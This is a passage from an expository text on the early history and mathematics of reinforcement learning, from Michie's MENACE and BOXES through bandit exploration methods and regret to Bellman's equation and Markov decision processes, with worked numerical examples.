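In 1951 Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built a machine from tubes, motors and clutches that modelled a rat running a maze. Its forty units, called SNARCs (Stochastic Neural-Analog Reinforcement Calculators), represented the connections between nerve cells. Success made the connections that had contributed to it more likely to pass a signal. In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a learning network on a digital computer, without special hardware.

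| Machine | What it sensed | What it could do | What judged it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Smith's rat, 1935 | Contact with the maze | Take either branch | The dead ends | Tabs on a disk |
| Walter's tortoise, 1949 | Light ahead, a push on the shell | Drive and steer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Minsky's SNARC, 1951 | Place of a simulated rat | Move the simulated rat | The experimenter | Strength of connections |
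| Shannon's Theseus, 1952 | Contact with a wall or the goal | Move to a neighbouring square | The walls and the goal | Relays under the floor |
| Farley and Clark's network, 1954 | Input patterns | Produce an output | A rule in the program | Strength of connections |

### MENACE, a player made of matchboxes

Donald Michie, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh, built a learning machine that needed no electricity. MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, always played first. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1963) counted 287 different positions that it could face, treating rotations and mirror images as the same position, though Chalkdust's *Menace* gives the number as 304. Each position had its own matchbox, with the board drawn on the front and coloured beads inside, one colour for each possible move. To find MENACE's move, Michie shook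 the box for the current position and tilted it so that a V-shaped partition caught one bead. Its colour decided the move.

The box for MENACE's opening move started with four beads of each colour, and the boxes for its second, third and fourth moves started with three, two and one of each. Michie left each box open after using it, and when the game ended he changed the beads in all the open boxes in the same way. After a win he added three beads of the colour MENACE had played, and after a draw he added one. After a loss he removed the bead that had decided the move.

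One of Michie's examples is a position at MENACE's second move. Seven squares are free, but because of symmetry only four moves are different, so the box starts with three beads for each move, in white, black, amber and red.

| | White | Black | Amber | Red | Chance of white next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3/12 = 25% |
| After a loss | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2/11 = 18% |
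| After a draw | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4/13 = 31% |
| After a win | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6/15 = 40% |

Because the boxes for later moves start with fewer beads, a loss changes the odds of late moves more than those of early ones. In the opening box, which has three colours, a loss cuts the chance of repeating the move from 33 to 27 per cent. In a fourth-move box with one bead of each of three colours, it cuts the chance from 33 per cent to zero. Michie reasoned that later choices in a game are more likely to be responsible for the result.

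Gardner (1962) reports in *How to build a game-learning machine* that Michie played MENACE 220 times over two days in the first tournament. Within about twenty games, the machine was opening only in the corner and drawing consistently. Michie then tried unsound moves to trap it, which worked until the machine learned to deal with them. He stopped after losing eight games out of ten.

Gardner overstated the result when he concluded that MENACE had become "a master player". MENACE drew at most four beads per game, each from a different box, and the first always came from the opening box. Over 220 games, that left at most 660 draws for the other 286 boxes, or little more than two each. MENACE must have had little practice in many positions, and it was good mainly at the games that Michie chose to play. Michie made much the same point when he wrote that learning against a random opponent is enormously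 harder than learning against a skilled or predictable one, who leads the learner into only a small part of the game.

Michie's computer version confirmed this. It ran on a Pegasus 2 at about a game a second and stored odds instead of beads. A win multiplied a move's odds. With a multiplier of 2, for example, odds of 2 to 3 (a probability of 2/5) rose to 4 to 3 (a probability of 4/7). Playing against random opponents, the program improved but never became infallible in either of two runs. Michie blamed reinforcements so strong that the program "jumped to premature conclusions". He then changed the program to judge each result against its average past result, so a draw would count as a success for a player that usually lost and a failure for one that usually won.

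Gardner designed a smaller machine for readers to build, which used 24 boxes and played a game with three pawns a side. The builder added no beads after a win, and after a loss removed only the bead for the machine's last move. In a typical run, the machine played perfectly after 36 games, 11 of which it had lost. Gardner noted that a builder who wanted the most wins in, for example, 25 games might do better to also add beads after wins, though bad moves would then take longer to disappear. The best rule therefore depends on whether the builder cares about final skill or about results along the way.

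### BOXES and the balancing pole

MENACE relied on a person to look at the board, find the right box and make the move. It had no time limit, and the game had a short list of positions. Balancing a pole on a moving cart requires a controller to act quickly, without a person's help, in a task with no short list of positions. The pole is hinged to the cart, and the controller must keep pushing the cart left or right along a short track so that the pole stays up. In 1964 Widrow and Smith trained a controller for this task by supervised learning, with a teacher who could already balance the pole.

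In 1968 Michie and Chambers described BOXES, which learned to balance a pole on a cart without a teacher. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track. The signal did not indicate which push had been wrong, or whether the pole had been impossible to save for some time.

Four numbers describe the situation: the cart's position, its speed, the pole's angle and how fast the pole is turning. Each can take any value in a range, so there are infinitely many situations. Michie and Chambers divided each range into a few bands and treated every combination of bands as one box, with the same push for every situation in the box. For example, five bands each for position and angle and three for each of the two speeds give 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 boxes.

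For each box, the program recorded how long the pole had stayed up after a push to the left and after a push to the right, giving more weight to recent runs. Suppose that in one box the pole lasted 40, 30 and 20 steps after pushes to the left, and 90 and 50 steps after pushes to the right. Ignoring the extra weight for recent runs, the averages are 30 and 70, so the program sets the box to push right. If the next run fails 10 steps after that push, the average for right falls to 50, and the setting stays the same. By counting the time to failure, BOXES turned a single failure signal into a different score for every decision in the run, with lower scores for pushes closer to the fall.

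Russell and Norvig (1995), in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, report that BOXES kept the pole up for more than an hour after only about 30 trials. It had trouble when the cart and pole started from positions different from those in training, because each box learns separately and experience in one doesn't help in the next. A box that is too large may include situations that need opposite pushes, but dividing each of the four numbers into ten bands would give 10,000 boxes, most of which the system would hardly ever visit.

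### Why such work became rare

Farley and Clark had already begun to lose interest in trial and error when they wrote their 1954 paper. Near the end of that paper, they expressed hope for systems that would classify patterns and generalise, and their second paper, in 1955, was entirely about that. As Barto points out, researchers can study classification without any reinforcement learning. If the examples are labelled, they also have good reason to use the labels, because each one gives the right answer at once.

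Many researchers moved from trial-and-error learning to learning from correct answers without noticing the change. Widrow and Hoff's ADALINE, a simple artificial neuron of 1960, learned from the difference between its output and the correct output, yet they compared its training to a boss who "continually seeks a better worker by trial and error". Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early pattern-recognising network called the perceptron, also used the language of reward and punishment for a system that learned from correct answers. Sutton and Barto think this confusion helps explain why research into genuine trial-and-error learning became rare in the 1960s and 1970s, since people believed they were already studying it.

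Artificial intelligence was also turning away from learning altogether. Mitchell writes in *Symbols versus Cybernetics* that the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College defined the new field and set it apart from several related efforts. Most researchers in the field came to favour symbolic methods, in which a program works on facts and rules that people have written down. By the 1970s, according to *A Rewarding Line of Work* in Communications of the ACM, most were working on expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules to problems such as diagnosis. Barto recalls that they regarded trial and error as a typical "weak method", one that works without much knowledge of the problem.

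### Was there little progress?

In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave Barto and Sutton its 2024 Turing Award for laying the foundations of reinforcement learning. In its citation, ACM mentions Turing's experiments and the checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote in the late 1950s, then says that "little further progress occurred in this vein of AI" in the following decades.

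Researchers worked on other learning systems in the same decades as MENACE and BOXES. From 1963 the New Zealand researcher John Andreae described STeLLA, a system that learned by trial and error and kept an internal model of its world. He later added an "internal monologue" for situations that the current observation did not fully reveal. STeLLA also had a "leakback process" that passed credit back from later events to earlier ones, much as modern methods do. Engineers and mathematicians were also studying learning automata, simple devices that adjust the probabilities of their actions after each reward.

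In 1973 Widrow returned to the subject with Gupta and Maitra, this time using learning by trial and error. They called it "learning with a critic", as opposed to learning with a teacher, and applied it to blackjack. If the player won, the learner treated its own decisions as the correct answers, and if the player lost, it treated the opposite decisions as correct. Suppose that +1 stands for taking another card and −1 for stopping, and that each correction moves the learner's weighted sum a tenth of the way to its target. If the sum for a hand is 0.2, the learner takes a card. A win then raises the sum to 0.28, and a loss lowers it to 0.08. The method needs decisions with exactly two options, since otherwise there is no single opposite. It also treats good decisions as wrong when the player loses through bad luck.

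ACM's statement is therefore wrong if it means that nobody had new ideas, but it is closer to the truth as a description of a field, because few of these projects led to others. Andreae's work was not well known, and Barto called Widrow's "an isolated foray". Ian Witten, whose work grew out of Andreae's, submitted a paper in 1974 that contains what seems to be the earliest published rule for what is now called temporal-difference learning. Sutton and Barto did not come across it until 1981, when they were finishing a similar method of their own. BOXES is the main exception, because they used its pole-balancing task in an influential 1983 study. Most of this history comes from Sutton and Barto, who revived the subject and might be expected to play down earlier work, but they also name nearly all the exceptions.

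### Keeping steady or doing better

The machines of the 1940s and 1950s also left open what a learner should try to achieve. A common view in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, was that it should keep certain quantities steady. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, who belonged to the same London dining club as Turing and Walter, built the homeostat on this principle. Time's *The Thinking Machine* describes four magnets, each centred above its box when the machine was "comfortable". If Ashby made them swing out of place, the machine tried other arrangements of its circuits until they came back. It had 390,625 possible arrangements, the number of ways to set four switches with 25 positions each (25⁴).

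The homeostat stopped searching once it found any arrangement that kept the magnets centred, and it had no way to rank such arrangements. A commuter who learned like this would want only to avoid being late. Once she found that the bicycle always got her to work 4 minutes early, she would never try anything else, even if a train would have got her there 12 minutes early every day.

In the 1970s Harry Klopf, a scientist working for the US Air Force, rejected the view that adaptive systems settle for balance. He held that they try to get as much as they can of what is good for them. He even described single nerve cells as hedonists that treat excitatory inputs as rewards and inhibitory inputs as punishments. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, Barto recalls that Minsky had similarly criticised homeostatic systems as very good at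 doing nothing.

For someone building a machine, Klopf's goal of maximising a quantity is more general than the goal of holding it at a set level. Suppose a heating system receives a reward equal to minus the number of degrees by which a room differs from 20. It gets −2 at 18 degrees, −3 at 23 and 0 at 20, so it maximises its reward by keeping the room at 20 degrees, as a thermostat would. Turning a thermostat into a maximiser is harder, because the builder would have to know the best attainable result in advance and set it as the target. Klopf's case is weaker as biology. Animals keep their temperature and many other quantities within narrow limits, and in Hull's theory food is rewarding because it reduces a need. The usefulness of maximising in a machine also does not show that single neurons do it.

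As an undergraduate at Stanford in the mid-1970s, Richard Sutton read everything he could find on machine learning and was disappointed that most of it was about pattern recognition. Klopf, whose work he came across in a library, was the only author he found who wrote about rewards. Sutton wrote to him, they met for lunch, and in 1978 Sutton joined a project at the University of Massachusetts that Klopf had persuaded the Air Force to fund. Barto had arrived as a postdoctoral researcher a year earlier. Their task was to find out whether Klopf's hypothesis was new and worth pursuing. They had five years of funding and had to deliver little more than a report.

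Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto were surprised by how little of the early literature dealt with learning from evaluation, despite its talk of trial and error. They decided that Klopf was right about what was missing, and much of their early work went into showing that reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning. The distinction did not depend on his claim about neurons.

### The agent in the textbooks

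Sutton remembers Klopf complaining that machine learning "had lost the idea of agents that could learn". The word "agent" was already used in computing. In *Scientific American* in 1984, the computer scientist Alan Kay traced the idea to John McCarthy in the mid-1950s and the term to Oliver Selfridge a few years later. They had in mind a program that could pursue a goal on a person's behalf and ask for advice when it got stuck. Control engineers spoke of a "controller" that sends a "control signal" to a "plant". Sutton and Barto chose "agent", "action" and "environment" for much the same things because more people would understand those words.

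Russell and Norvig organised their 1995 textbook around the agent, which they defined as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors (called "actuators" in later editions). A robot's sensors might be cameras and its actuators motors. In MENACE, Michie's eyes were the sensors and his hands the actuators, so on this definition the agent was the matchboxes and Michie together. Walter's tortoise qualifies on its own, with its photocell, touch contact and two motors, and so does a thermostat. Neither learns, but the definition requires only perceiving and acting. An agent that learns from reward also needs a signal that scores its actions and a rule for changing its behaviour in response.

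## Changing behaviour after a reward and deciding how much to explore

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between turning left and turning right, and finds out at once whether the turn earned a reward. No turn affects the rewards for later turns. Even in this simple case, a builder has to decide how much one result should change the learner's behaviour, and how often the learner should try an option that currently looks worse.

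### Making a successful action more likely

In the early 1950s the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller turned the law of effect into a formula. Let p be the probability that the learner turns right. In the form that Minsky gave in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), a rewarded right turn changes p to

qp + (1 − q),

where q is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This moves p a fraction 1 − q of the way towards 1. With q = 0.9, one reward takes p from 0.50 to 0.55, and a second takes it to 0.595. An unrewarded right turn changes p to qp, so it would fall from 0.50 to 0.45. After a left turn the two changes swap places, and a reward lowers p. Like MENACE, and unlike a P-type machine, this learner changes by degrees.

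The value of q determines how quickly p changes. Starting from 0.5, p passes 0.95 after 22 rewarded right turns in a row if q = 0.9, but only after 230 if q = 0.99. Minsky pointed out that a small q lets the learner adapt quickly when its environment changes, while a q close to 1 makes learning slower but less affected by luck. He admired a compromise in Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which gave each new result a weight of 1/16 at first and reduced the weight in stages to 1/256.

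Now suppose right is the correct turn on 70 per cent of trials and left on the other 30 per cent, in random order. Whichever way the learner turns, the rule moves p towards the side that was correct. About 70 per cent of the moves are therefore towards the right, and p settles around 0.7. The learner is then correct on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of trials. Always turning right would make it correct on 70 per cent.

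Psychologists call this behaviour probability matching. Minsky thought researchers had overrated its importance and called it "not an especially rational strategy". He suggested estimating how often each option succeeds and always choosing the one more likely to succeed. In his view, there is usually no reason to mix choices except against a hostile opponent, who could exploit a predictable player.

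The rule does even less well when both options usually fail. If choosing right is rewarded on 20 per cent of tries and choosing left on 10 per cent, p averages 0.9 / (0.8 + 0.9), or about 53 per cent. Choosing right brings a reward twice as often, but the learner hardly prefers it because frequent failures on both sides keep pushing p back towards 50 per cent.

### Learning only from success

One remedy is to leave p unchanged after a failure. Let d₁ be the probability that a right turn earns a reward and d₂ the same for a left turn. On any trial, one of three things happens:

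- The learner turns right and gets a reward, with probability p × d₁, and p rises by (1 − q)(1 − p).
- The learner turns left and gets a reward, with probability (1 − p) × d₂, and p falls by (1 − q)p.
- The learner gets no reward, and p stays the same.

The expected change in p is therefore

p d₁ (1 − q)(1 − p) − (1 − p) d₂ (1 − q) p = (1 − q) p (1 − p)(d₁ − d₂).

With q = 0.9, p = 0.5 and reward probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the expected change is 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.01. It favours the better option at every p between 0 and 1, so the learner no longer settles at matching. Policy gradients, which researchers later used to train neural networks, also shift probabilities directly towards actions that earned more reward.

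However, the factor p(1 − p) approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. When p is close to 0, the learner almost never turns right, so it rarely gets the rewards that would raise p again. Suppose that q = 0.5 and p starts at 0.5. The chance that the first reward comes from the left is 30 per cent, and p then drops to 0.25. The chance that the next reward also comes from the left is 56 per cent, then 75 per cent, and it keeps rising towards 100 per cent. Multiplying the whole sequence of chances gives a probability of about 9 per cent that every reward the learner ever receives comes from the worse option. With q = 0.9, the learner gets stuck on the worse option in fewer than one run in a thousand.

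Researchers at first missed this and reported the rule as optimal in the engineering literature, as Narendra and Thathachar (1974) recount in *Learning Automata*. The argument was that the expected value of p rises on every trial and cannot exceed 1, so p must approach 1. But a rising average can level off below 1. If nine runs in ten end with p at 1 and the tenth ends with p at 0, the average levels off at 0.9. Narendra was correcting his own mistake, since he and a colleague had published the original claim. He and Thathachar concluded that a builder can make the chance of a wrong ending as small as desired by making each step smaller, but that faster learning almost always makes wrong endings more common.

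These rules belong to the study of learning automata, which the Soviet mathematician Michael Tsetlin began with a device that used no probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes a version with N memory positions for each of two actions. A success moves the automaton one position deeper into its current action, and a failure moves it one position back. It switches to the other action only if it fails at the shallowest position.

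With reward probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, an automaton with one position per action chooses the better action 70 per cent of the time, which is matching again. Two positions per action raise this to 84 per cent, three to 93 and five to 99. The extra memory stops a short run of bad luck from changing the automaton's behaviour. It helps much less if both actions usually fail, because the automaton stays near the point where it switches. With reward probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, it never chooses the better action more than about 57 per cent of the time, however many positions it has.

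### The bandit problem

Minsky's alternative, always choosing the option with the best estimate, is called a greedy policy. It can also lead to repeatedly choosing a worse option. After the commuter's first three bus rides, the bus looked worse than the bicycle. If she follows a greedy policy, she never takes the bus again, so she never finds out that it is better on average. Minsky recognised this difficulty and wrote that deciding how often to depart from the estimated best choice, "in order to gain information", was a problem in many fields.

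Statisticians had already posed the problem of how much to explore. In 1933 William Thompson considered how to choose between two treatments for the next patient when there is only a little evidence about each. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) asked how to choose which of two coins of unknown bias to toss each time if each head pays a dollar. The general version is now called the k-armed bandit problem, after an imagined slot machine with k levers, each paying out at its own unknown rate.

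Robbins first analysed the rule of keeping the same coin after a head and switching after a tail. This is the Bush and Mosteller rule with q = 0, and for coins that land heads 70 and 30 per cent of the time it also gives heads on 58 per cent of tosses. In the long run, it earns at most 17.2 cents a toss less than always using the better coin. Picking a coin at random can earn as much as 50 cents a toss less.

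He then showed that the average loss can fall to zero. The player tosses the coin with the better average so far, except on certain tosses reserved in advance for each coin, which become increasingly rare. For example, coin A might be reserved for tosses 1, 10, 100 and so on, and coin B for tosses 2, 20, 200 and so on. Each coin gets an unlimited number of tosses, so both averages approach their true values, while the forced tosses take up a vanishing share of the total. The guarantee doesn't cover how quickly the loss falls, and with the list above, an unlucky start could leave the player on the worse coin for thousands of tosses.

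How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how many trials the learner has left. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe how to find the best plan exactly by considering every possible sequence of results and reasoning backwards from the last trial. Suppose one option is known to succeed 60 per cent of the time, and a new one could have any success rate from 0 to 100 per cent, all equally likely. The new option's expected success rate is only 50 per cent. With three trials left, the best plan that starts with the new option earns 1.78 rewards on average, while staying with the known one earns 1.80. With four trials left, the figures are 2.43 and 2.40, so the new option is now worth trying, because the learner has enough trials left to benefit if it succeeds. This calculation soon becomes too large for many options and long runs, so builders use simpler rules.

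### Regret and its lower limit

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore recommend judging such rules by regret, the total reward a learner can expect to lose by not behaving optimally from the start. With two options, regret is the difference between their reward probabilities, d₁ − d₂, multiplied by the expected number of times the learner picks the worse one. A learner that matches probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 picks the worse option 300 times in 1,000 trials, so its regret is 0.4 × 300 = 120 rewards, and it loses another 120 in every further 1,000 trials.

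In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Robbins proved a limit on how slowly regret can grow. If a rule works well whatever the success rates happen to be, then for a large number of trials n its regret is at least about

((d₁ − d₂) / K) × ln n, where K = d₂ ln(d₂/d₁) + (1 − d₂) ln((1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁)).

K measures how much evidence each trial of the worse option gives that its success rate is d₂ rather than d₁. For rates of 0.7 and 0.3, K is 0.34 and the limit is about 1.2 × ln n. Each tenfold increase in the number of trials therefore adds at least 2.7 lost rewards, or about seven more trials of the worse option.

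The logarithm appears because misleading evidence becomes exponentially rarer with the number of tries. To reduce the chance of a lasting mistake to about one in n, the learner therefore needs a number of tries proportional to ln n. If the success rates are 0.7 and 0.6, the limit rises to about 4.4 × ln n, because each wrong choice loses less reward but the learner needs far more of them to tell the two options apart.

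### Three ways to explore

The simplest method, called ε-greedy, explores at random at a small fixed rate. The learner usually picks the option with the best average so far, but with probability ε it picks an option at random. With ε = 0.1 and two options with average rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, it eventually finds the better one but still picks the worse one on 5 per cent of trials for as long as it runs. This loses 20 rewards in every 1,000 trials, or 20,000 over a million trials, where the Lai and Robbins limit is about 16. A builder can avoid this by lowering ε over time.

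Kaelbling, Littman and Moore raise another objection, that random exploration is as likely to try a hopeless option as a promising one. One answer is to choose each option with probability proportional to e^(estimate/T), where T is called the temperature. With estimates of 0.7 and 0.3, the learner picks the better option 98 per cent of the time at T = 0.1 and 60 per cent at T = 1. Language models have a similar temperature setting that controls how varied their output is. But the probabilities in this method still don't depend on how much evidence supports each estimate.

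Upper confidence bounds do take account of it. Lai and Siegmund (2018), in *Herbert Robbins*, trace this approach to the work of the 1980s, including the 1985 proof. In a common version, the learner picks the option with the highest value of

average reward + c √(ln t / N),

where t is the number of trials so far, N is the number of times the learner has tried that option, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose that c = 1 and that after 100 trials the learner has tried right 90 times, with an average of 0.70, and left 10 times, with an average of 0.50. Right scores 0.70 + 0.23 = 0.93 and left scores 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the learner picks left. If the average for left stays at 0.50, the learner goes back to right after 16 more tries. Because ln t keeps growing, it will test left again from time to time, but less and less often. The regret of this method grows only logarithmically.

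Under Thompson's rule of 1933, the learner chooses each option with probability P, the probability that it is the best one given the evidence so far. For rewards of 0 or 1, the learner can do this without calculating P. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) starts by treating every success rate as equally likely for each option. After s successes and f failures, the plausible success rates follow a bell-like curve called the beta distribution, with parameters s + 1 and f + 1, which narrows as results accumulate. On each trial, the learner draws a random success rate from each option's curve and picks the option with the highest draw. If right has succeeded three times in four and left has succeeded once in three, right is better with probability 5/6, so the learner picks it with that probability.

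This is also a kind of matching, but *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) distinguishes it from the psychologists' version. The learner matches the probability that an option is best, not the rate at which it gives a reward. As evidence builds up, this probability approaches 1 for the better option, even if that option gives a reward only 70 per cent of the time, so the learner gradually stops switching between options.

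In the short run, Thompson's rule makes more mistakes than a greedy policy. In the example above, it picks the worse option with probability 2 × 5/6 × 1/6, or 28 per cent, while the greedy policy does so only 17 per cent of the time. *On the Theory of Apportionment* (Thompson, 1935) gave the same formula for this risk, and justified the rule on the ground that it equalises the risk of wrongly assigning each treatment. The modern justification is that the extra mistakes provide information.

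*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) has an example that shows where those extra choices go. The first of three options has succeeded about 600 times in 1,000 and the second about 400 times in 1,000. The third has an estimated success rate of 0.4 as well, but from only eight trials. Random exploration would try the second and third equally often. Thompson's rule practically never tries the second, which is almost certainly worse than the first, and picks the third about one time in ten. (The tutorial gives 18 per cent for the third option, but its own parameters imply about 10.)

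Technology companies began using Thompson's rule in the 2000s to choose which version of a web page to show. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) argues that the case for it is at least as strong in medicine, where a wrong choice harms a patient. In an interview published as *Celebrating 70* (2012), the statistician Don Berry says Thompson's design is arguably better than the equal groups used in most trials. The argument is strongest when results arrive quickly. If a treatment takes a year to show its effect, most patients will have joined the trial before there is any evidence to guide their assignment.

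### A test on 2,000 problems

Sutton and Barto compared several of these methods on 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten options each. They drew each option's true average reward from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and added noise with the same standard deviation to every reward. Each learner made 1,000 choices per problem. Always choosing the best option would have earned an average of about 1.55 per choice.

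The greedy learner improved slightly faster than the others at first, then levelled off at a reward of only about 1 per step. It found the best option in about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first tries of the best option had given low rewards, and it never tried that option again. The learner with ε = 0.1 usually found the best option sooner than the one with ε = 0.01, but could never choose it more than 91 per cent of the time. Since a random choice earns 0 on average in this test, the ε = 0.1 learner's average reward per step cannot go much above 0.9 × 1.55, or about 1.4. The learner with ε = 0.01 improved more slowly but had a ceiling of about 1.53, so it would earn more over a long enough run.

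A greedy learner can also explore if its initial estimates are far too high. In one version of the test, Sutton and Barto set every initial estimate to 5. Whatever the learner picked then gave a smaller reward than estimated, so it moved on to another option and tried all of them several times. It did worse than the learner with ε = 0.1 at first and better later. Upper confidence bounds did best overall, though Sutton and Barto warn that they are hard to extend to problems with many states.

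These results depend on the amount of noise and on the options staying the same. Without noise, a greedy learner that had tried each option once would know the best one and could stop exploring. With more noise, exploration would matter more. If the options change over time, the learner has to keep exploring. For example, a commuter who gave up on the bus years ago will not find out that it now has its own lane without trying it again. The learner should also give recent rewards more weight, as the Bush and Mosteller rule does.

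A builder can often tell whether a learner is exploring too little or too much from its learning curve, a plot of average reward against the number of trials. If it explores too little, the curve rises quickly and flattens early. Separate runs level off at different heights because each has settled on whichever option looked good at the start, and more training does not help. If it explores too much, separate runs level off at similar heights, all below the reward the learner could get by using what it has already learned. The builder can check by switching exploration off for a while. The reward jumps at once if the learner was exploring too much, but barely changes if it was stuck on a poor option.

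## Stating the goal as expected reward over time

In a bandit problem, a choice affects only the immediate reward, but in most tasks it also affects what the learner can do next. A builder then has to decide how to weigh later rewards against earlier ones, and risky rewards against sure ones. Mathematicians and economists worked out answers to both questions between the 1940s and 1960, but AI researchers made full use of them only in the late 1980s.

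### Expected utility

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument for judging gambles by an average in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944. They assumed that a person's preferences meet a few conditions. The person can rank any two gambles, and the rankings never form a circle. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change their order. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. If these conditions hold, one can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

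To find these numbers for the commuter's wet mornings, we give her best outcome, 10 minutes early, a utility of 1 and her worst, 15 minutes late, a utility of 0. We then ask what chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, she would value the same as the bicycle's certain 4 minutes early. If she says 0.9, then 4 minutes early has a utility of 0.9. The bus gives her the best outcome eight times in ten and the worst otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.8 and she should cycle. If she cared only about the average number of minutes, she would say 0.76, and she should take the bus.

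The theorem covers a single choice between gambles. In a task with many steps, the outcome is the whole sequence of events. The theorem gives that sequence one utility, but this utility need not be a sum of separate rewards, one for each step. Reinforcement learning adds the assumption that it is, and researchers still dispute whether every goal fits this assumption.

### Bellman's recurrence

Richard Bellman was a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In *Eye of the Hurricane*, Bellman (1984) recalled spending the autumn of 1950 looking for a name for the study of decisions made in several stages. He wrote that Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, hated the word "research", so he chose "dynamic programming". In an extract reprinted by Dreyfus (2002), he called it "something not even a Congressman could object to". Wilson did not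 take office until 1953, so the story can't be quite right.

Bellman's main idea was that, whatever the first decision is, the rest of a best plan must be the best plan from the situation that decision leads to. A decision-maker who knows the best total obtainable from each situation can therefore choose the decision with the highest sum of immediate gain and later total, without comparing whole plans.

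Bellman's *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957) studies this idea in a setting with chance, using a problem that came from equipment replacement. Each year a firm keeps an ageing machine or buys a new one, and the machine's condition next year depends partly on luck. For each decision, the firm adds this year's return to the best total for the remaining years, averaged over the machine's possible conditions by probability. It then picks the decision with the largest sum. Lloyd Shapley had described a similar process a few years earlier, with two players whose moves jointly affect the next state.

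### The parts of a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process, or MDP, moves in steps numbered t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step t the agent is in state Sₜ and takes action Aₜ. It then receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and arrives in state Sₜ₊₁. To specify the process, a builder lists the possible states and the actions available in each, and gives one function:

p(s′, r | s, a)

This is the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, if the agent takes action a in state s. For each pair of s and a, these probabilities add up to 1.

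The definition assumes the Markov property, which means that the probabilities depend only on s and a, and not on anything earlier. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, since a builder can often meet it by adding information to the state's description. In the pole-balancing task, the angle of the pole would not be enough, because a pole leaning slightly to the left may be falling or swinging back up. Adding the speed and direction of its rotation removes the ambiguity.

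The return from step t is the sum of all later rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum is finite even when the process never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. The return also satisfies Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, and much of the theory uses this recursive form.

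A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. Its value function v_π(s) is the expected return for an agent that starts in s and follows π. The action value q_π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes a and follows π afterwards. For the best possible policy, the values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

v∗(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv∗(s′)]

Here v∗(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from s. Σ adds up the results for every possible next state and reward, each weighted by its probability, and maxₐ gives the largest total over all actions. Each state has one equation. In an MDP with finitely many states and γ below 1, the equations have exactly one solution.

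Once the agent knows v∗, it needs to look only one step ahead. It picks the action with the highest expected sum of reward and the discounted value of the next state. The greedy policy that did badly on bandit problems is optimal here, because v∗ already accounts for all later rewards.

### Low and High

Suppose an MDP has two states, Low and High. In Low, the action "take" gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in Low, while "climb" gives a reward of 0 and moves the agent to High. In High, the only action is "take", which gives a reward of 2 and leaves the agent there.

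With γ = 0.9, the equation for High is v∗(High) = 2 + 0.9 × v∗(High), so v∗(High) = 2/0.1 = 20. Climbing from Low gives no immediate reward but leads to High, so it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. Always taking in Low is worth only 1/0.1 = 10, so the agent should climb.

| γ | Value of High | Climbing from Low | Always taking in Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
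| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 198 | 100 |

Climbing is the better choice only when γ is above 0.5. Compared with taking, it gives 1 less reward now and 1 more at every later step. Those later gains are worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds the initial loss of 1 only when γ is above that value.

With γ = 0.9, an agent that takes once in Low and then climbs gets 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. This is the optimal action value of "take" in Low, and it is only 0.8 less than the value of climbing. A learner whose estimates are off by 1 could therefore choose the wrong action, even though always taking is worth 8 less than climbing.

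Chance affects the calculation only through averages over possible outcomes. If a climb succeeds with probability ½ and otherwise leaves the agent in Low, the value v of climbing satisfies v = 0.9 × (½ × 20 + ½ × v), so v is about 16.4. With γ = 0.9, climbing is better than always taking if it succeeds more than one time in nine.

If the discount factor is too low for the task, an agent can learn to settle for less reward than it could get. With γ = 0.4 it settles in Low and gets 1 per step when it could get 2. Its learning curve flattens early, as it would if the agent explored too little, but here every run flattens at the same height. More exploration doesn't help, because the agent's estimates are correct for the goal it was given.

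### Value iteration and policy iteration

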